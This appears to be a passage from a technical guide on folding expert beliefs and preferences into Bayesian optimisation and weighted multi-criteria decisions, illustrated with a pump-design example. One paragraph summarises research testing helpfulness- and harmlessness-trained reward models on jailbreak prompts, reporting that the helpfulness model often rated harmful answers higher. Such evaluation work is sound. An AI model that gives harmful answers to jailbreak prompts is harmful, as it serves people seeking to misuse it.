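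HapBO's limit, however, doesn't loosen over time. With *a* = 0.9, E scores 0.6 and D scores 1 at both trial 10 and trial 100, and E outscores D only if its acquisition value rises above ten times D's.

| Method and setting | E's score at trial 10 (D = 1) | E's score at trial 100 (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| πBO, β = 10 | 0.06 | 3.8 |
| HapBO, *a* = 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| HapBO, *a* = 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

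The choice of *a* therefore matters. In HapBO, a language model translates a written statement of the belief into a fixed format before the search starts. A formula then calculates *a* from the stated confidence and the source of the belief. A belief that the user states directly gets full credit for its source, while one from the language model's own knowledge of the field gets 0.65. A belief stated by a very confident expert gets *a* = 0.9, the maximum. The formula ignores whether the expert has been right before, or has ever had the feedback needed to find out. Giroux and colleagues call their rule simplistic and expect users to replace it.

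### What happened when the belief was wrong

The developers of all four methods tested them with deliberately wrong beliefs. They disagree about how well πBO copes.

| Test | Wrong belief | Trials | Result for πBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hvarfner and colleagues | Narrow peak at the worst known point | 100 | Roughly caught up with ordinary Bayesian optimisation |
| *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* | Broad peak at the edge of the search space, far from the best point | 80 to 140 | The belief misled it more often than it misled ColaBO |
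| Fehring and colleagues | Regions known to perform poorly | 500 | Recovered with one kind of surrogate but not with another |
| Giroux and colleagues | Peak at the worst setting | 16 | Less robust than HapBO |

Hvarfner and colleagues tested πBO on three problems with two, six and eight variables, and ran each search 20 times. Their wrong prior was a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 1% of each variable's range. With this prior, πBO started badly but ended about as far from the best possible result as ordinary Bayesian optimisation. With a higher β, πBO made better use of good priors but recovered more slowly from bad ones.

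The ColaBO experiments used five mathematical test functions with four to seven variables, again with 20 runs each. ColaBO generally caught up with ordinary Bayesian optimisation before the trials ran out, and πBO did so less reliably. Three of πBO's authors also worked on ColaBO, so they had no obvious reason to make πBO look bad, although they did have a newer method to promote.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since a method can recover on three problems and struggle on five others. The width of the prior seems unlikely to explain the difference. Raising a bell curve to the power β/*n* widens it, multiplying its standard deviation by √(*n*/β). If β is a tenth of the number of trials, the curve ends up about 3.2 times as wide. A prior with a standard deviation of 1% of the range would still be very narrow by then, while the 25% used in the ColaBO tests would have spread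 to about 80% and be nearly flat. On the formula alone, πBO should have recovered more easily in the ColaBO tests.

That leaves the test functions, the noise in the measurements and the software. In a side experiment in the ColaBO study, which used good priors and a different type of Gaussian process from the main tests, about half of the πBO runs had numerical problems after roughly 60 trials. Some of πBO's poor showing in the main tests may still have come from how the researchers programmed it.

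Fehring and colleagues found that recovery from deceptive beliefs also depended on the surrogate. πBO recovered when the surrogate was a Gaussian process, but with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, only the version of DynaBO that rejected bad beliefs recovered. Hvarfner and colleagues had reported that πBO also recovered quickly with random forests after they adapted it to them, so the surrogate's effect remains in dispute.

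The tests suggest that πBO with a Gaussian process usually recovers from a wrong belief if it has a hundred trials or more. They give much less reason to expect recovery within a few dozen. πBO works very well when the belief is sound. In the ColaBO study, it was the best method overall on five tuning tasks with good priors and 40 trials. A team that is fairly sure of its belief might therefore choose πBO, but a team with a hunch it can't explain would do better with a method that discards a belief sooner.

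DynaBO's test is useful, but it sometimes accepts misleading beliefs and rejects good ones. Rejecting beliefs improved results on every task with a deceptive prior except one, training a language model, where the test often failed to detect the deception. On two other tasks it rejected good beliefs, and πBO outperformed DynaBO until the researchers supplied a second belief. An optimistic estimate also tends to favour regions with few measurements, so the test is probably weakest early in a search.

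Giroux and colleagues tested HapBO, the most recent of these methods, on 40 tasks of choosing settings for machine-learning models, with 16 trials per search and ten runs per task. A language model supplied the beliefs. When those beliefs were good, HapBO's final error was on average 0.0026 above the lowest possible, compared with 0.0039 for ColaBO and 0.0092 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. About 70% of the improvement over ordinary Bayesian optimisation came from random forests, one of the five kinds of model tested, and two kinds showed no improvement.

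Giroux and colleagues then moved each belief to the worst setting on the list. HapBO did worse at first but recovered better than every rival method in the main comparison except BORA, which uses a language model during the search. A separate comparison gave πBO and HapBO identical priors. They performed equally well when the prior was good, and HapBO did better when the prior was misleading. Giroux and colleagues accept that, with few trials, a misleading belief can still make HapBO perform worse than a search with no belief.

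In the same 40 tasks, good beliefs cut the final shortfall by about 55% compared with ordinary Bayesian optimisation at every level of trust *a* from 0.1 to 0.9. With misleading beliefs, the shortfall grew as *a* increased. Low trust therefore kept nearly all of the benefit and avoided much of the harm. Higher trust may work better on other problems, as Giroux and colleagues point out, but a team with an untested hunch has a good reason to start low.

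Almost all of these beliefs were artificial, but Giroux and colleagues tested one statement from a real expert in a search for the electrode on a rat's brain that produced the strongest response in a given muscle. The expert said that the top row and the two outer columns of electrodes usually worked best. With this statement, HapBO needed less than half of its 12 trials to match the final result of ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The language model's own prediction brought no improvement. This is good evidence that a short statement from someone with the right experience can help, though the expert in this case was largely right.

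Experts who are wrong are unlikely to favour the worst point in the search space. The engineers' conventional pumps, for example, work, but less efficiently than A. Such a belief may be harder to overturn, because tests in the favoured region keep giving decent results. The closest evidence comes from what Fehring and colleagues call local priors, which favour good settings close to the best found so far. They think these priors resemble human behaviour more closely. Local priors usually sped up the search, but on one image-recognition task they worsened the results of both πBO and DynaBO, and πBO's more.

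### What the guarantees leave out

Most of these methods come with mathematical guarantees that a wrong belief can't ruin the search. For πBO with expected improvement, Hvarfner and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss after *n* trials is at most

(max π / min π)^(β/*n*)

times the worst-case loss of ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The factor approaches 1 as *n* grows. With priors between 0.01 and 1 and β = 10, it is 1.6 at trial 100 but 10 at trial 20. A team with 20 prototypes thus has a guarantee that allows ten times the loss. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't promise that.

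HapBO's corresponding factor is 1 / (1 − *a*(1 − π(*x*\*))), where π(*x*\*) is the plausibility that the belief gives the best candidate, *x*\*. If that plausibility is 1, the factor is 1, so the belief does not worsen the bound, however wrong it is about other candidates. If the plausibility is 0, the factor is 5 at *a* = 0.8 and 10 at *a* = 0.9, and it stays the same however long the search runs. The proof also assumes noise-free measurements, which are rare in pump tests.

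Giroux and colleagues show that, with noisy measurements and a different acquisition function, a fixed wrong belief can keep leading the search to worse choices indefinitely. For example, if two pumps have true efficiencies of 1 and 0.5, and a belief multiplies the better pump's acquisition value by 0.2, the search eventually tests the better pump but spends nearly all its trials on the worse one. That may be acceptable in a workshop, where only the best design found matters. But if every trial is a pump installed in a village, most villages get the worse pump.

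Fehring and colleagues' guarantee that DynaBO recovers from misleading beliefs holds only as the number of trials approaches infinity, but real searches are short. Deep-learning experiments typically involve fewer than 50 full training runs, according to Hvarfner and colleagues, and Giroux and colleagues have searches of 8 to 30 trials in mind. Most of the recovery experiments were several times longer than that. If a misleading belief takes 100 trials to overturn, a search that ends at trial 20 will leave it in place, and the team may take the result as confirmation.

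The guarantees also cover only candidates included in the search. No belief in HapBO can remove a candidate, but the team still has to set the range of each variable before the search starts, and this excludes every candidate outside those ranges. The team should therefore set wide ranges and express its doubts through the prior.

None of these safeguards corrects the objective. Fehring and colleagues acknowledge that DynaBO inherits any risks in how people formulated the problem, and the same is true of the other methods. In the earlier example, where the objective rewarded conventionality and pump B won, a method that quickly abandons a wrong prior would only find B sooner.

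## Setting objective weights by hand

Suppose the engineers have given a good reason for rewarding conventional pumps, and the team agrees to add conventionality to the objective. The team still has to choose a formula that combines conventionality with efficiency, and then the numbers that go into the formula. The formula alone can rule out a pump, whatever numbers the team chooses.

### Five ways to combine two criteria

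The weighted sum is the simplest formula. With a weight *w* on conventionality and 1 − *w* on efficiency, the three pumps score

A: 0.9 − 0.7*w*

B: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

C: 0.7 − 0.2*w*

A and B tie at *w* = 0.3, where both score 0.69. A wins at any lower weight and B at any higher one. C never wins, because it beats A only at weights above 0.4 and B only at weights below 0.2.

C loses at every weight even though it is on the Pareto front. A weighted sum treats 0.1 of efficiency as always worth the same amount of conventionality. At the weight that gives A and B equal scores, a pump with C's efficiency would need a conventionality of about 0.67 to match them, and C has only 0.5. An engineer might reasonably think a moderately familiar pump is good enough, but no value of *w* can express that preference. Trying every weight from 0 to 1 is otherwise a useful check, but here it would show the team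 only A and B, and they might conclude that no compromise was available.

With a hard constraint, the team sets a limit on one criterion and maximises the other. If it requires a conventionality of at least 0.5 and then takes the most efficient pump, C wins. This assumes that nothing could make up for falling just short of the limit, and that exceeding it is worth nothing. Those assumptions are about right for safe drinking water but odd for conventionality, since a perfectly efficient pump that scored 0.49 would lose to C. If the team looks only at the pumps that passed, it also can't tell how much efficiency it lost by imposing the constraint. It can find out by loosening the limit. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 makes A eligible and raises the winner's efficiency from 0.7 to 0.9.

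In goal programming, which dates from the 1950s, the team sets a target for each criterion and looks for the pump that misses the targets by the least. With targets of 0.8 for efficiency and 0.6 for conventionality, A misses the conventionality target by 0.4, B misses the efficiency target by 0.2, and C misses each by 0.1. B and C tie if the team adds up the shortfalls, but C wins if it minimises the largest shortfall. Where the criteria have different units, such as litres and dollars, the team must also rescale the shortfalls before adding them, and the choice of scale implicitly weights the criteria.

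Goal programming assumes that reaching a target is enough. A pump that exactly met targets of 0.6 and 0.4 would have no shortfall, so the method could return it even though C is better on both criteria. Low targets can also entrench existing designs. Engineers who have only worked with pumps like B might set the efficiency target at 0.6, and any efficiency above that would then not count in A's favor.

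A lexicographic ordering ranks the criteria and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. A wins if efficiency comes first, and B wins if conventionality does. This assumes that no gain on the second criterion can make up for even the smallest loss on the first. With conventionality first, a pump that scored 0.91 for it would beat B even if its efficiency were close to zero. And if the team measures the first criterion finely enough, ties almost never occur, so the second has almost no effect. The team can avoid this by treating small differences as ties. If any pump within 0.2 of the best efficiency counts as equally efficient, A and C tie, and C wins on conventionality. The result then depends on how large a difference the team is willing to ignore.

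The team can also compute the Pareto front first and let the engineers choose from it. This suits people who are better at judging examples than stating rules, and it lets the engineers see C, and what they would give up by choosing each pump, before they commit. However, if engineers pick B out of habit, they leave no weight or limit for anyone else to question. The front also becomes unwieldy when there are many criteria, because a pump stays on it by being the best on just one. A program can try to infer weights from the engineers' choices, but if it assumes a weighted sum, no weights will explain a choice of C.

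| Method | Setting | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | *w* below 0.3 | A |
| Weighted sum | *w* above 0.3 | B |
| Hard constraint | Conventionality at least 0.5, then highest efficiency | C |
| Goal programming | Targets 0.8 and 0.6, smallest maximum shortfall | C |
| Lexicographic | Efficiency first | A |
| Lexicographic | Conventionality first | B |
| Front first | Engineers choose from A, B and C | Any of the three |

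For the pumps, constraints fit the agreed requirements best, since a more efficient pump can't make up for unsafe water. If only a handful of pumps meet the requirements, the team should show the engineers the whole front. If thousands do, the team will probably need weights, at least to shorten the list.

### What a weight means

An engineer might say that efficiency is twice as important as conventionality. Taken literally, that gives *w* = 1/3, and B wins 0.70 to 0.67. This may surprise the engineer, who said that efficiency matters more.

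The statement is ambiguous because it doesn't mention amounts. The three pumps range from 0.6 to 0.9 in efficiency and from 0.2 to 0.9 in conventionality. In the weighted sum, *w* applies to each unit of conventionality, and the range for conventionality is more than twice as wide as the range for efficiency.

Swing weighting is a way of asking about amounts. The team describes an imaginary pump that is as bad as the worst candidate on both criteria, so it scores 0.6 for efficiency and 0.2 for conventionality. It then asks which criterion the engineer would rather raise to the best level on offer. Suppose the engineer chooses efficiency. The team gives that swing 100 points and asks how many the other swing deserves. If the engineer says 50, efficiency is again "twice as important", but now the engineer means that raising efficiency by 0.3 is worth twice as much as raising conventionality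 by 0.7. Converted to the original formula, this gives

*w* = (50 / 0.7) / (50 / 0.7 + 100 / 0.3) ≈ 0.18,

and A wins easily. In this example the first question settles the matter, because A has the best efficiency and the worst conventionality, and B has the reverse. An engineer who prefers the efficiency swing prefers A to B.

### Errors people make when they give weights

Swing weighting depends on people noticing how much the candidates differ. If a new set of candidates covers only half the previous range on some criterion, the swing on that criterion is worth about half as much, so its weight should fall accordingly. In experiments, people adjust their weights too little. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found this with both methods it tested.

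The size of the error depends on how the team asks for weights. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the results on an index that is 0 if people ignore a change in a criterion's range and 1 if they fully adjust their weights for it. People who simply rated the importance of each criterion scored 0.12. Those who used swing weights scored 0.62, and those who said how much of one criterion they would trade for another scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

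Monat's car example shows how much this can matter. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord is the best of three cars on everything except price, but it costs $16,100, while the Cavalier costs $15,900. The buyer rescales each criterion so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10, which turns a $200 difference into the full 10 points. The Cavalier then wins with 7.0, and the Accord comes last with 3.0. (Monat prints 0.3, but his weights give 3.0.) If the buyer adjusts the weights fully for the narrow range of prices, the Accord wins with 8.2. With the partial adjustment that Fischer found for swing weights, the Cavalier still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

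Monat designed the example to produce this error, and he accepts that adjusting too little often doesn't change the decision. But similar judgements occur in practice. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed 61 environmental and energy cases. In a wind farm case, a stakeholder gave a one-point difference in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. It seems more likely that the stakeholder was weighing the words "acceptance" and "cost" than these specific differences, though they may really have valued acceptance that highly.

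Monat would rather fix the scale than train people to adjust their weights. On his global scale, 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best levels the person has met, hopes for or can imagine, whatever the current candidates offer. People can then use the importance weights that come naturally to them. This avoids the error with the cars, but it makes the result depend on where people put the ends of the scale. Engineers who have never seen an efficiency above 0.7 might score 0.7 as a 10, and A would then score no higher on efficiency than C. For a team worried about entrenchment, swing weights based on the real candidates seem safer, provided somebody checks them with a few direct trade-offs.

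People may also spread weight too evenly. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) proposed in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* that people start by giving every criterion the same weight and then adjust too little towards their actual views. Suppose an engineer would, on reflection, give conventionality a weight of 0.2. If the engineer starts at 0.5 and moves only halfway, the team will write down 0.35, and B will win instead of A.

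The evidence for this error is mixed. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, asked 146 students to weigh criteria for choosing public transport. Swing weighting led to more even weights than two methods in which people compare criteria in pairs. Grouping the criteria under broader headings reduced this tendency in all five methods they tested. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of the tendency in real cases. The lowest weight on a main objective averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and the two were nearly equal in only 5% of the sets of weights. Nearly all of those cases used grouped criteria, which may explain part of the difference. Stakeholders in a real dispute also probably hold stronger views than students in an experiment.

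Averages can make the problem look worse than it is. As Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, averages over large groups tend towards even weights and don't describe individuals. If one engineer wants *w* = 0.1 and another wants 0.9, the average is 0.5, which neither wants. A team that uses the average will build B and may not notice that the engineers disagree.

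The evidence is stronger that people give a criterion more weight when it is split in two. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, and all five experiments on splitting that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed found a difference. Suppose the engineers give efficiency a weight of 0.75 and conventionality 0.25, so that A wins. Conventionality is then replaced with "familiar parts" and "familiar operation", and the engineers give 0.2 to each and 0.6 to efficiency. If each design scores the same on both halves as it did on conventionality, conventionality's total weight rises to 0.4 and B wins, even though the engineers' views about pumps haven't changed.

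Warnings don't reliably prevent this. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias still appeared among people who had been told to avoid it, and some students treated the task as a calculation whose aim was to remove the bias. Splitting could favour existing views because people can usually list more aspects of what they know well. Engineers might name five ways a pump can be familiar but list efficiency as a single item.

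Weighing the broad headings first and then dividing each heading's weight among its criteria limits the effect, but it can cause the opposite error. If one heading contains two criteria and another contains five, all equally important, the second heading should get two and a half times the weight of the first. People seem not to allow for this. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights that Marttunen and colleagues could compare, criteria under the heading with the fewest got more weight on average than criteria under the heading with the most. Some of those differences may reflect people's real preferences, since nobody knows their true weights.

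Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, recommend ranking the criteria before weighing them, stating the ranges and checking the answers with a second method. They also advise against using proxies as criteria, because people give proxies more weight than the goals behind them. Marttunen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave too much weight to the level of pollution compared with the illness it caused. The engineers may likewise give conventionality too much weight if they mainly want it as a sign that villagers can get a pump repaired. The simplest check for the pumps is to tell the engineers that any weight above 0.3 means giving up 0.3 of efficiency to get B, and ask whether they would accept that.

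### What it costs to respect a preference

Errors in the weights would matter less if respecting people's preferences required little sacrifice. Lustosa and Menzies argue that this is usually the case in interactive search-based software engineering, where programs search for good software designs or project plans and ask people what they prefer along the way.

Their program is called WHUN, short for "WHat U Need". A solver first generates thousands of valid plans, and WHUN sorts them into a tree by similarity. At each step it asks about at most six features on which two groups of plans differ. It discards one group, along with any plans in the other that contradict the answers. It ranks the remaining plans only after this pruning. Lustosa and Menzies had worried that the pruning would remove the best plans, but WHUN's final choices ranked within the top 0.1% of the plans sampled.

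The answers were random, though, as were the data on past defects and past use. The ranking also rewarded plans that matched the answers, with a weight of 1.5 on unmet preferences and 1 each on cost, past defects and past use. Lustosa and Menzies took the 1.5 from earlier work by Araújo and colleagues. The result is a percentile, so it doesn't show how much worse the chosen plan was than the best one.

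The random answers are the most serious problem. They were unrelated to how good a feature was, so the plans that survived the pruning probably included good and bad ones in roughly the usual proportions. A prejudice, by contrast, consistently favours certain designs, and those designs may be worse.

Lustosa and Menzies also offer a counting argument. WHUN fixes about 20 of the 128 yes-or-no options in their project-planning model. They calculate 2²⁰/2¹²⁸, call it about a trillionth, and conclude that the optimiser still has all but a trillionth of the options available. That fraction is actually about 3 × 10⁻³³, and it is the wrong one to use. Fixing 20 options leaves 108 free, so the share of combinations that remains is

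2¹⁰⁸ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000.

The preferences therefore leave about one combination in a million, which is still an enormous number before the model's constraints rule most of them out. But the number left doesn't show whether any of them are good. If the 20 fixed options hardly affect the outcome, the best plans will survive in some form. If one of those options determines whether the project tests its software, a single wrong answer can remove every good plan while leaving half of all combinations in place. *SNEAK* (Lustosa, Patel and colleagues, 2021) repeats the argument and describes a later program whose results came within 1% to 3% of the best sampled.

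Lustosa and Menzies report a larger loss for an earlier method by Ferreira and colleagues, in which users state a preference for every feature. On models with 50 features, its best score fell by 13% on average. Their wording is confusing, since they also describe the method as "reaching 13%" of the best solutions, which would be far worse. They blame the loss on the shortcuts that such methods use to ask fewer questions. The preferences could also have lowered the score, and their summary doesn't give enough information to separate the two effects.

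A team can measure how much a preference worsens results on the other criteria by running the search with and without it and comparing the winners on those criteria alone. With the three pumps, rewarding conventionality at any weight below 0.3 leaves A as the winner. Just above 0.3, the winner changes to B, which is a third less efficient.

A weighted sum does put a ceiling on this cost. If another pump beats A, its gain in conventionality must be large enough to pay for the efficiency it gives up, so

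efficiency lost ≤ *w* / (1 − *w*) × conventionality gained.

With *w* = 0.1, no pump can win by giving up more than 0.11 of efficiency, however conventional it is. At *w* = 0.5 the limit rises to 1, the whole scale. A small weight therefore limits how much efficiency can be lost to a preference. Hard constraints have no such limit, and WHUN's pruning treats every answer as a hard constraint.

Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, prove a similar result for dividing goods among people who dislike inequality. When those people influence the objective, the loss in total welfare, as measured by the original objective, grows at most in proportion to how strongly they dislike inequality, regardless of how many people there are. But one person's relative loss can grow in proportion to the number of people. Similarly, a province that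 chose a single conventional pump for all its villages might lose little efficiency on average, while one village with unusually deep groundwater got almost no water.

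## Learning objective weights from feedback

People make predictable errors when they state weights, but most engineers can say which of two pumps they would rather install. A program can infer weights that would explain a series of such choices. The engineers then don't have to state any weights themselves, but they won't know what the inferred weights reward unless somebody shows them.

### From a choice to a weight

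The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The program shows an engineer two candidates.
2. The engineer picks one, and the program records the choice.
3. The program adjusts the weights to fit the choices so far.
4. The program works out which pair would reveal most about the weights and shows that pair next.
5. The program stops after a set number of questions, or when new answers no longer change which candidate comes out best.

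The third step needs a formula that connects weights to choices. Most programs use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each pump has a value *v*, here *w*₁ × efficiency + *w*₂ × conventionality, and the chance that the engineer picks B over A is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*(B) − *v*(A))).

This is one version of the S-shaped curve described earlier. Equal values give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The likelihood of a set of weights is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the choices people actually made:

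L(*w*) = P(choice 1) × P(choice 2) × … × P(choice *n*).

The program looks for the weights with the highest likelihood. It can do this gradually, by changing the weights after each choice:

new weights = old weights + step size × (1 − *p*) × (scores of chosen pump − scores of rejected pump),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the engineer's choice. A choice that the model already expected therefore changes the weights very little.

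Suppose the weights start at 1 for efficiency and 0.5 for conventionality. A is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.00 and B is worth 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05, so the model gives B a 51% chance of beating A. The engineer picks B, which scores 0.3 less than A on efficiency and 0.7 more on conventionality. With a step size of 1, the new weights are

efficiency: 1 − 0.49 × 0.3 ≈ 0.85

conventionality: 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.7 ≈ 0.84.

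The model now gives B a 58% chance. After one answer, conventionality's share of the total weight has risen from a third to a half. To limit such jumps, programs often take smaller steps or refit the weights to all the answers at once. If the engineer picked B every time, the best-fitting weights would keep growing, because larger weights would always make those choices slightly more probable. A penalty on large weights prevents this.

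A question is most useful when the model can't predict the answer and the candidates differ a lot. For a single weight, the information in one answer is *p*(1 − *p*) × (difference on that criterion)², so comparing two equally conventional pumps gives no information about the weight on conventionality. Under the starting weights, A scores almost the same as both B and C. But A and B differ by 0.7 in conventionality, while A and C differ by only 0.3, so comparing A with B gives about five times as much information about that weight.

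### Reasons missing from the list

One engineer might pick B because villagers can get its parts, and another because it looks like the pumps they trained on. Either choice moves the two weights to 0.85 and 0.84, because the program receives only the choice and the pumps' scores on the two listed criteria. Spare parts aren't on the list, so the program attributes the choice to conventionality, the only listed criterion on which B scores higher.

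This does little harm as long as conventional pumps are also the ones with available parts. Now suppose a workshop designs pump F, with an efficiency of 0.8 and a conventionality of 0.1, entirely from parts that every village shop sells. An engineer who cares about parts might like F best. But A beats F on both listed criteria, so no positive weights can make F win, however many questions the engineer answers. A pump that looked exactly like B but needed imported seals would also score as well as B.

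The team can add parts supply to the list of criteria. Suppose A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.9 on it, the same as their scores for conventionality, and its weight starts at 0. Choosing B then raises both weights by 0.34, because one answer can't show which criterion mattered. To separate them, the team needs pairs that differ on one criterion but not the other, such as B and the look-alike with imported seals. If no such pump exists, engineers can compare descriptions. An engineer who has no preference between B and the look-alike probably didn't choose B for its parts supply.

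Asking engineers why they chose a pump can help the team find missing criteria, although the chemists in Kutchukian and colleagues' study were poor at reporting which properties influenced them. Even with a complete list of criteria, the team can't use choices alone to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, a problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

### Other kinds of feedback

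The Choice Perceptron also asks people to choose between two candidates, but it has a simpler update. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, give it for criteria on which lower scores are better. For the pumps, where higher scores are better, it becomes

new weights = old weights + step size × (scores of chosen pump − scores of rejected pump).

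This rule has no factor of 1 − *p*, so an expected answer moves the weights as far as a surprising one. With a step size of 1, choosing B moves the weights from (1, 0.5) to (0.7, 1.2), and four such choices in a row would push the weight on efficiency below zero. The rule is quick to compute, but, as with goal programming, the team has to rescale criteria that have different units. Foschini and colleagues got the best results on average by dividing both values of each criterion by the higher of the two in the current pair.

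To choose a pair, the Choice Perceptron takes the best candidate under the current weights and looks for another that is good but different. It cares less about the difference with each question, so after a few rounds the other candidate is often just the runner-up. Often the best candidate also dominates it, which makes the answer obvious. Foschini and colleagues' own method, MACHOP, excludes dominated candidates and gives each criterion *i* a priority of

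*u*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ + 2√(ln *Q* / *N*ᵢ).

*Q* is the number of questions so far, *N*ᵢ is the number in which the candidates differed on criterion *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of those *N*ᵢ questions in which the person picked the candidate that was better on that criterion. Suppose that, in 20 questions, the pumps differed in efficiency 16 times, and the engineer picked the more efficient one 12 of those times. They differed in conventionality 4 times, and the engineer picked the more conventional one once. The priorities are 1.6 for efficiency and 2.0 for conventionality, so MACHOP puts more emphasis on finding a pair that differs in conventionality, the criterion with less evidence.

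Foschini and colleagues tested both methods with 30 people, who compared explanations of steps in a Sudoku puzzle. The participants then chose between each method's explanations and the smallest ones, which use the fewest facts and rules. After 30 questions, they preferred MACHOP's explanations to the smallest ones 71% of the time and the Choice Perceptron's 45%. After 50 questions, the figures were 73% and 39%. The researchers think the Choice Perceptron had overfitted, so asking more questions isn't always better. The study shows that MACHOP learned what people liked, but they did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone solve a puzzle.

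A team can also ask for a separate comparison on each criterion, such as which pump is easier to repair and which is easier to operate. The answers can identify a score for each criterion, but not how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used data of this kind from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had picked the more helpful answer from some pairs of chatbot answers and the less harmful one from others. They trained reward models, which score answers in place of people, on each set separately. They tested these models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

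The model trained on helpfulness picked the answer people found more helpful 73% of the time, but it scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above the safe one 52% of the time. The model trained on harmlessness made that mistake only 4% of the time, but it picked the more helpful answer no more often than guessing would. Each model had learned its own criterion, and someone still had to decide how to combine the two criteria.

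If experts have little time, a team can use their past decisions. *Efficient Utility Function Learning for Multi-Objective Parameter Optimization with Prior Knowledge* (Khan, Dietrich and Wirth, 2022) describes a program that fits a weight and a curve for each criterion. Experts give it one batch of preferences among past results, plus general rules such as "a lower value is better". The curve can level off, so the program can learn that a moderately conventional pump is good enough, which a weighted sum of the original scores can't represent.

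For example, the curve could turn a conventionality of 0.2 into 0.4, and anything of 0.5 or more into 1. With a weight of 0.3 on the new scores, A gets 0.75, B gets 0.72, and C scores highest at 0.79.

Many different curves can usually fit a few past decisions. Khan and colleagues therefore keep a large sample of plausible curves and weights, and look for the candidate with the best average score across them. They tested the method on four problems, including the design of a car for side impacts, using simulated experts whose true preferences they had set. These tests can show whether the method recovers an expert's preferences, but not whether those preferences were sensible. Khan and colleagues warn that the method may reflect and reinforce human biases. Past decisions may also include few unusual designs, as with the pump records discussed earlier.

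Inverse reinforcement learning needs only a record of what an expert did. It looks for weights under which the expert's decisions would have been about the best available. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a university admissions board known for its fairness. The program assumes that the board is maximising something like

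score = *w*₁ × accuracy + *w*₂ × demographic parity + *w*₃ × equal opportunity.

Demographic parity is highest when two groups have the same acceptance rate, and equal opportunity is highest when qualified members of both groups have the same acceptance rate. The program starts with a random decision rule and compares the rule's results on these measures with the board's. It finds the weights that best separate the two sets of results, works out the best rule for those weights, and repeats this until its results are close to the board's.

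Blandin and Kash tested the method on two income data sets and one on housing in Boston. They report that it recovered experts' preferences and that the weights could guide decisions in a new domain. But the method can describe preferences only in terms of the measures on its list. If the board also favoured applicants from familiar schools, the method might wrongly record this as a preference about accuracy or fairness and apply it elsewhere.

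In *Automating reward function configuration for drug design*, Urbonas, Ajileye and colleagues (2023) describe a method by Sundin and colleagues in which chemists give yes-or-no judgements on molecules that a program has generated. The program uses the answers to learn how to score the molecules' properties and combine the scores, so chemists don't have to adjust the formula by trial and error. Urbonas and colleagues accept that this works for generating molecules, but object that chemists often disagree about which molecules to prioritise.

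They replaced the chemists' judgements with laboratory results. Their program ranks one molecule above another only if the first is closer to the project's targets on every test, and then learns a formula that reproduces those rankings. The researchers applied it to past data from four drug projects and compared its rankings with each project's overall evaluation of the molecules. The learned formulas matched or outperformed the project teams' own formulas, with gains of up to 0.4 in rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement). In two projects, they did so only in later rounds. People had also written the overall evaluations, so the test did not remove human judgement entirely.

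Laboratory results still don't determine which trade-off to prefer. Pumps A, B and C are all on the Pareto front, so these results alone would give the program no rankings to learn from.

### What comparisons can recover

Real choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out when they do and what the model learns when they don't. The model fits only if the odds multiply. If engineers pick B over C three times as often as the reverse, and C over A twice as often, they must pick B over A six times as often. With enough data that fit this pattern, the model recovers the true probability of each choice among the pairs that people compared. It recovers the pumps' values only up to an added constant, because adding 1 to every value would not change any of these probabilities.

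If the odds don't multiply, the model converges to the closest probabilities it can express, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Pairs that people compared more often count for more. Suppose engineers comparing three pumps pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. If they compare each pair equally often, the model gives all three pumps the same value and predicts 50% for every pair, however many comparisons they make. Pukdee and colleagues found a similar lasting error in a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, where the model's predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the choices fitted the model and 6.6 points when they didn't.

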